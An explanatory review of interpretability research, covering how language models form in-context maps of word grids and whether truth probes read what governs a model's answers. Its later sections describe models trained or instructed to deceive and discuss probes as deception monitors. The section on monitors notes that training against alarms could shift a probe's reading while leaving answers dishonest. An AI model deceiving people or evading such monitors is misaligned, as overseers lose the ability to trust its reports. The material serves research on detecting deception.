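Lepori and colleagues gave the same rules to four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly, which shows that they could learn the rules.

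The two Gemini models could often identify that a walk came from a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid. This test was lenient, since an answer counted as correct even if every word was in the wrong place. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid and the nature of the rule improved their accuracy, but not to 100 per cent.

Written reasoning did not consistently help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so the results don't show whether the models had an internal map that they didn't use. The results are also weak evidence about reasoning models released since.

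### A map made of neighbouring words

The grid in the activations may be a by-product of a simpler process. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama continues the walk by copying. In an induction circuit, attention heads called previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Other heads, called induction heads, then attend to positions where the preceding word matches the current one, and predict the word found there. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, the predicted word is always a valid neighbour.

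Park and colleagues argued against copying as an explanation because accuracy did not rise as it would in a model that recalls every word after seeing it once or twice. But this rules out only near-perfect recall, and an induction circuit may need more repetitions.

Arditi set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured the total probability on valid neighbours:

| Heads removed | Probability on neighbours | Grid in the activations |
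|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Removing 32 random heads lowered the probability only to about 0.85. Without the induction heads, Llama still represented the map but lost much of its ability to continue the walk.

The four-word line shows how previous-token heads could produce a map. Give each word a separate direction, so that apple is (1, 0, 0, 0), bird is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. All the words are equally far apart, and the normalised energy is 0.5. Now add to each word the average of its neighbours:

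- apple: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- bird: (½, 1, ½, 0)
- milk: (0, ½, 1, ½)
- sand: (0, 0, 1, 1)

The energy falls to 2/11, or 0.18, and the distance correlation is 0.97, almost as high as for the perfect line. Arditi applied the same step to random vectors for the 16 words and recovered the 4 × 4 grid. Both measures can therefore indicate a good map when the activations record only which words occurred together. Arditi acknowledges that this account is incomplete, because previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk but the grid becomes clear only much later.

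### Edits that change the next word

A by-product can still affect predictions. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the last word's activation along the map's main directions to match the average activation of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57 per cent of cases when they edited two directions and 68 per cent when they edited three. The rate was 17 per cent without an edit and 16 per cent with a random vector.

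Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, deleted three directions that contained most of the map. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while deleting three random directions had no effect. When the 32 strongest previous-token heads had already been removed, deleting the map lowered the probability from 28 to 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads contribute to the predictions.

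These tests show that the directions matter for continuing the walk, but not that the model uses the layout of the grid. If the map consists of mixed-in neighbours, the same directions also help record which words appeared together, and an induction circuit needs that record. Three random directions out of 4,096 are also a weak control, like the six in Dawes and colleagues' tree experiment.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish copying from knowledge of the layout. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on walks over a grid and over a ring that ended with the same word, then replaced the final activation in the ring run with the one from the grid run. At layer 30, the replacement transferred 98.7 per cent of the preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours. It also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word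 in the ring walk.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers the structure in addition to copying. However, the 1,400-token grid walk had probably crossed all those connections many times. By layer 30, the copied activation could already contain neighbours that induction heads had retrieved from that walk. Adding a single "grid minus ring" vector recovered 44.9 per cent of the preference, while random vectors had almost no effect, but it was much less effective for the neighbours missing from the ring walk.

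### Worked examples from other grids

A reply to Lepori and colleagues, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models can use the map more when complete demonstrations precede the question. Each demonstration contained a walk, examples of the two-step rule and an answer. Each also arranged the words differently, so the model could not copy the answer from an earlier grid. Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three demonstrations, all with the same arrangement, without success.

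Adding up to 32 demonstrations raised accuracy in three Qwen3 models on all five layouts tested. Probes identified neighbouring words equally well with any number of demonstrations, so the map was no clearer. But the models encoded it along different directions when given demonstrations, and probes trained on those activations failed on activations from prompts without demonstrations.

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues deleted its directions from the representations of the words in the final walk at every layer, retraining the probe and repeating the deletion 20 times. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer, compared with equally large deletions in random directions. The difference was greater with demonstrations than without. With demonstrations, the map also became clearer in the example words, and attention from the final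 position shifted towards the walk, as one would expect if the models were now carrying the map's information to where it was needed for the answer.

Matsutani and colleagues say that the model only partly uses the map, and that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating words already used. Their measure tracks only the correct answer, so it could also miss some use of the map when there are no demonstrations. For example, a model that used the map but moved one step instead of two would appear not to use it.

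### Copying the map into the examples

The map may fail to help with two-step rules because later layers cannot use it or because it doesn't reach the words in the examples. It may also only record neighbouring words, with no usable layout. A swap followed by an edit could help distinguish these explanations.

The experimenter would take a prompt without demonstrations and replace the activations of the words in the examples and the question with the averages for the same words at the end of the walk. This should happen early enough for later layers to compute with the result. Lepori and colleagues likewise suspect that making the map available to earlier layers would help. In a second run, the experimenter would also exchange two words' positions along the map's main directions and leave the rest of their activations alone:

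| Accuracy after copying | Answers after the exchange | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Follow the new positions | The map is usable but did not reach the examples |
| Rises | Stay the same | The copied activations helped in another way, such as through a record of neighbours |
| Stays low | Stay the same | The map is inert for this rule |

The last result could also mean that the copied activations were damaged or went into the wrong layer. To check, the experimenter should repeat the exchange with Matsutani and colleagues' demonstrations in the prompt, where deleting the map does affect the answers. If the answers follow the new positions only with the demonstrations, the failure without them more likely comes from the model's use of the map than from the edit.

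## Truth probes: what a probe reads and what governs the answer

In the grid experiments, models often gave wrong answers about a map that a probe could decode from their activations. The same mismatch can arise for a single fact. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may classify "Paris is in France" as true while the model, because of its instructions or training, answers that it is false. The model may have encoded the fact but given an answer that contradicts it, or the probe may have picked up a property that usually accompanies truth but has no influence on the answer.

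### Conditions for calling a reading a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation of truth should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about claims that the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives paraphrases the same value, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
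- Uniformity: the same decoding method works in every domain. A direction that means "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic would fail.
- Use: the model draws on the representation when it works out what to output.

Accuracy alone is a weak test of a truth probe. Researchers must score probes on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested truth probes trained without negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe that detected familiar pairings of words would fail in this way.

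We can test whether a representation of truth is coherent without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation cannot treat both "even" and "odd" as likely. However, a representation of "most Westerners believe this" would be nearly as coherent as one of "this is true", so coherence cannot show that a representation tracks truth.

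A probe can check the first three conditions, but the fourth requires an intervention. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading a direction and steering along it together as a stricter test than either alone.

On a related account by the philosopher Harding (2023), discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), activations represent something only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent it. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. *Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also prefers a general account of representation, not tied to a particular task.

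Because a model can be wrong, a false output from a truth probe may mean that the probe failed or that it correctly read a false belief. Training a probe on correct labels favours directions that track the facts, so such a probe is poorly suited to finding the model's mistakes.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of this ambiguity by training models to make known mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The model should therefore accept "12 + 34 = 46" for Alice and "12 + 34 = 56" for Bob. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion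 parameters, on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would follow Bob's rule, while a probe that had learned to read the truth would keep giving the correct answer. They summarised the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

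(*A* − *A*_floor) / (*A*_ceiling − *A*_floor).

Here *A* is the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling from a probe trained and tested with correct labels on Alice's prompts.

The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. It applied logistic regression jointly to two activations per prompt, one with each possible answer appended. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

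Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answer. The truth was still decodable from the final layer, where a probe trained on Bob's prompts with the correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice.

Most of the models received only small, low-rank changes to their weights during fine-tuning, which may have helped preserve the original knowledge. When fine-tuning changed all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69 per cent of the gap in the harder test, compared with 76 per cent for the same models with low-rank changes.

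### Reflecting an activation across its average

To test whether the probes' directions affected the answers, Mallen and colleagues reversed each activation's position along a direction:

*h*′ = *h* − 2[(*h* − μ) · *w*]*w*,

where μ is the average activation and *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. An activation three units above the average along *w* moves to three units below it, and everything perpendicular to *w* stays the same.

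One study compared directions from logistic regression with difference-in-means directions, which run from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Reflecting activations along the difference-in-means direction had a much larger effect on the model's output than reflecting them along the logistic regression direction.

The earlier example with activation (*v* + *n*, *n*) and output score *v* + 2*n* shows how this can happen. Let *v* be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let *n* be unrelated noise that averages zero:

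| Method | Direction | Activation after reflection | Score after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | (1, −1)/√2 | (*n*, *v* + *n*) | *v* + 2*n* |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | (−*v* − *n*, *n*) | −*v* |

Reflecting along the direction that perfectly reads *v* only swaps the two numbers, so their sum stays the same. The difference in means reads *v* less accurately because it includes the noise, but reflecting along it reverses *v*'s contribution to the score.

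The reflection experiment does not fully connect the two findings. Its effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best from Alice to Bob. Mallen and colleagues suggest that errors from the edit may build up over the remaining layers. In early layers, reflecting along any probe's direction left the answers at chance, probably because it produced off-distribution activations. Mallen and colleagues also scored the edited models against Bob's wrong rule. A clean reversal of the answers would push this AUROC towards zero, so a value near 0.5 could mean that the edit had only damaged the model.

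### Binding a job to a person

Real texts contain several facts, and a monitor has to match each one to the right person. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) decode whole statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from the activations of the 40-layer model Tulu-2-13b.

The method first applies one probe for each kind of word (names, countries, occupations and foods) at every position in layer 20. Each probe returns a value, such as "nurse", or nothing. The direction for a value is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values of its kind.

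An activation contains a part that identifies the word and a part, called a binding vector, that is similar for words that belong together. The method then pairs each attribute with the name whose binding vector is most similar to its own. In "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the binding vector at "nurse" should be closer to the one at "Greg" than to the one at "Laura".

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) had already given causal evidence for binding vectors. Feng and colleagues also show that the subspace they use to compare these vectors mediates binding in the model. The binding part of the decoded record therefore has better causal support than the direction found by an ordinary probe.

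The researchers trained the probes on sentences from simple templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each text contained six facts about two people. The researchers scored the decoded facts with the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct facts in the output divided by the number of distinct facts in the text and output combined. A decoder that swapped the two people's countries would output four correct facts and two false ones, for a score of 4/8, or 0.5. The probes came within 10 per cent of the score obtained by asking the model directly.

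The decoded facts were more faithful to the text than the model's own answers in three adversarial settings: prompt injections (text that directs the model to misbehave), backdoors (bad behaviour that training has tied to a trigger) and gender bias. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often encode the situation faithfully but give answers that are unfaithful to it.

The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. Because of the causal mask, an instruction placed after a story cannot change the facts recorded at the story's words. It is therefore unsurprising that probes read those facts faithfully, but their readings do not show which information reaches the position where the model answers. To test this for gender bias, an experimenter could swap the binding vectors of Greg and Laura. If the model kept giving the stereotyped answer, it would not be relying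 on the recorded pairing.

### When truth and the expected answer share a label

A truth probe can also be wrong on every deceptive answer when the truth is fully readable. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival:

| Secret bit | Speaker | Prescribed answer |
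|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 0 |

For allies, the bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either, and its training data can't show which. For rivals, the two are opposites, so the same probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it deceived the rival in every test trial. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, while probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable, although the first score alone could suggest that the model had hidden or inverted what it knew. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the gain is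 not entirely due to separating the labels.

The ally-trained probes read the bit correctly in earlier layers and followed the prescribed answer only in later ones. Mallen and colleagues saw a similar change with depth in their models, and their Alice-only training had the same ambiguity.

Jayabahu claims only that the bit is decodable, not that the model uses what the probe reads. A model that always tells a rival the opposite of the bit must use the bit somehow. But the prompt states the bit, so the probe may read a copy that doesn't affect the answer. Even if steering along the probe's direction had no effect, the model could still depend on the bit.

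### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

A direction that both reads truth and affects answers may combine parts that do only one of these things. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates the parts of a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which received instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. If a sparse autoencoder's features have strengths *fᵢ* and directions **d**ᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

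Σ *fᵢ*(**w** · **d**ᵢ),

where **w** is the probe's weight vector.

The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how much small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. They then subtracted sets of 16 features from the activation. Removing features high in both rankings changed 13.0 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1.0 per cent for random ones. The probe's reading, by contrast, shifted more when they removed probe-only features (a relative shift of 0.24) than when they removed shared ones (0.05).

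The separation is real but incomplete, because removing probe-only features changed six times as many answers as removing random ones. The gap narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only ones changed 8.5 per cent. The small overlap between the rankings is more informative than the gap, whose direction is partly built into the method because shared features had to rank high for their influence on the answer.

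Removing the shared features did not make Gemma more honest. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, while accuracy stayed at or below its original 40 per cent. If Gemma had represented a statement as true and then inverted that representation to deceive, removing evidence of truth should have pushed its answers towards "True". The shared features therefore seem closer to a signal for answering "True" than to a representation of truth that it inverts, although Gemma followed the instruction to deceive only part of the time.

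Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, separated the two kinds of feature by tracing computations backwards. They replaced the feed-forward layers with a sparse approximation whose features are easier to follow. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces:

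| Concept and model | Probe score, intact | Score without probe-only features | Tokens changed | Score without output-only features | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Truth, Gemma-2-2B | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Truth, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

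In both models, the features used to detect toxicity are cleanly separated from those used to predict the next token. This makes sense, because a model can detect abuse quoted in a report and still continue with an inoffensive word.

The separation is weaker for truth. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens, while removing the features shared by both traces lowered the probe's score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed 67 per cent of tokens. In Llama, removing the probe-only features left the truth probe's score unchanged, so we can't tell from that test what the probe depends on. The 100 per cent changes in the last column are less surprising than they seem, because the method selected those features for supporting the original token.

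### Causal questions that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a large gap between what probes decode and what models answer, in models not trained to deceive. They asked yes-or-no questions about invented worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained the probes only on questions where the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense, then tested them on 80 questions where it did not. In all eight models, the probes recovered the answer supported by the prompt with at least 96.9 per cent accuracy, while the models' own answers were right only 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

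Ding and Zhang describe the spoken answers as reverting to common sense. But common sense gives the wrong answer to all of these questions, so a model that always followed it would score zero. A bias towards one word could explain scores near 50 per cent. Always answering "yes" would score 47.5 per cent, exactly DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat's score, and always answering "no" would score 52.5 per cent, the top of the range. These matches don't prove that either model answered this way, but accuracy alone cannot rule it out.

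The interventions on Qwen2.5-7B used 30 pairs of commonsense prompts that differed in which event was the cause, and measured how far the model's predictions differed within each pair. Deleting the direction along which the paired activations differed most removed 96.3 per cent of this difference, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore matters for distinguishing the paired prompts. But LEACE, a method designed to remove all linear information about a label, reduced the difference by only 21.6 per cent, so the direction may carry more than the answer.

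Pushing the activation along the same direction changed accuracy on the anti-commonsense questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. Ding and Zhang treat this as a limit of their test, not as evidence that the direction has no effect. Replacing the whole layer 27 activation with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57.1 per cent of the 42 answers Qwen had got wrong, well above the controls. But this layer is at the end of the network, so the copied activation could already contain the right "yes" or "no". The corrections therefore show that the activation carries an answer, as with the swaps just before a named candidate, but they do not show that the model had worked out the causal relation and failed to express it.

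### Steering towards the truth

If a model represents the right answer but doesn't use it, strengthening that representation might correct the output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by adding truth directions at layer 15. Most directions specific to one domain made the model more truthful, with an average gain of 0.05 on the paper's scale. A direction that captured truth across domains made the model less truthful, and the direction specific to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) reduced truthfulness even more.

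The general direction changes the answers, but it changes them the wrong way. It does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, but the results give no sign that the model uses it as a record of truth. The paper suggests that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, but that reliable intervention needs domain-specific directions.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested edits made once, as a model commits to its answer. Pushing along a direction for refusal changed whether the models declined to answer. But no push along any tested direction corrected more than three of the 30 questions that the models had answered wrongly. The models may not have known the answers, and although a push can change a "no" to a "yes", it can't supply a name or date that the model never retrieved.

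The same paper compared probes trained before and after the final normalisation step. They discriminated equally well, but the probe trained before normalisation had half the causal effect. Like the comparison between logistic regression and difference in means, this shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of its direction's causal effect.

### Two explanations of a mismatch

The evidence that a model records a fact is strongest when a probe tracks the truth in contexts it was not trained on, as it did for Bob. If the probe also works on new wording and other languages, it is less likely to be reading a superficial correlate. The binding vector results add causal evidence that the model uses part of the decoded record in ordinary reading. A correlate is more plausible when the probe fails on negated sentences, or when removing the features it reads changes the probe's output but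 few of the model's answers. Failed steering is weaker evidence for a correlate, because the model may use another direction or, as the parity experiments showed, keep another copy of the information.

A model can also use a recorded fact to produce a false answer. A liar who always gives the opposite of the truth depends on it as much as an honest speaker does. Comparing honest and deceptive contexts under the same edit can reveal this. In Jayabahu's game, suppose the secret bit is 1, so the model answers 1 to an ally and 0 to a rival. An experimenter then changes the probe's reading from 1 to 0:

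| What the edited direction carries | Answer to an ally | Answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The bit, which the model uses | 0 | 1 |
| The answer the model is about to give | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing the model uses | 1 | 0 |

Only the first result would show that the probe reads the fact on which the false answer depends. The edit would have to come before the model has chosen its answer and be strong enough to change the answer to the ally. A second copy of the bit could also produce the result in the last row, so a null result would need the checks for redundant encoding.

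### Using a truth probe as a monitor

A monitor only needs to track the truth when the model's answer is false, so it can work without reading the representation that the model acts on. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than the model's answers can still help if it makes different mistakes. But an AUROC of 0.79, their best result on Bob's hard questions, means the probe ranks a false statement above a true one about a fifth of the time. Disagreement between such a probe and the model is a reason to check the answer, but by itself it is weak evidence of deception.

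A monitor that reads a correlate is also easier to mislead. Removing 16 probe-only features from Gemma shifted the truth probe's reading considerably but left about 94 per cent of the answers unchanged. Training that rewarded a model for avoiding alarms might produce similar changes, which would reduce the alarms without making the model more honest. This would be harder if the monitor depended on features the model needs for its answers.

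A probe's training data should include cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. Jayabahu's ally-only probes were perfect on the data available for checking them but almost always wrong on deceptive answers. To collect such cases, someone has to know when a model is deceiving, which may be impossible for the questions where a monitor would be most useful.

Retraining the probe for each new situation can also make a model seem to invert the truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. The AUROCs of these probes for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For the prompt where the two probes differed most, both were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080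 and the unchanged one 0.986.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a monitor that doesn't need to identify the true answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts whose pattern of outputs was unusual. With the best probes, the monitor separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well on tasks where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it detected the change in behaviour, not just the name "Bob". A flag shows that the model is processing a question unusually, but someone still has to check whether the answer is wrong.
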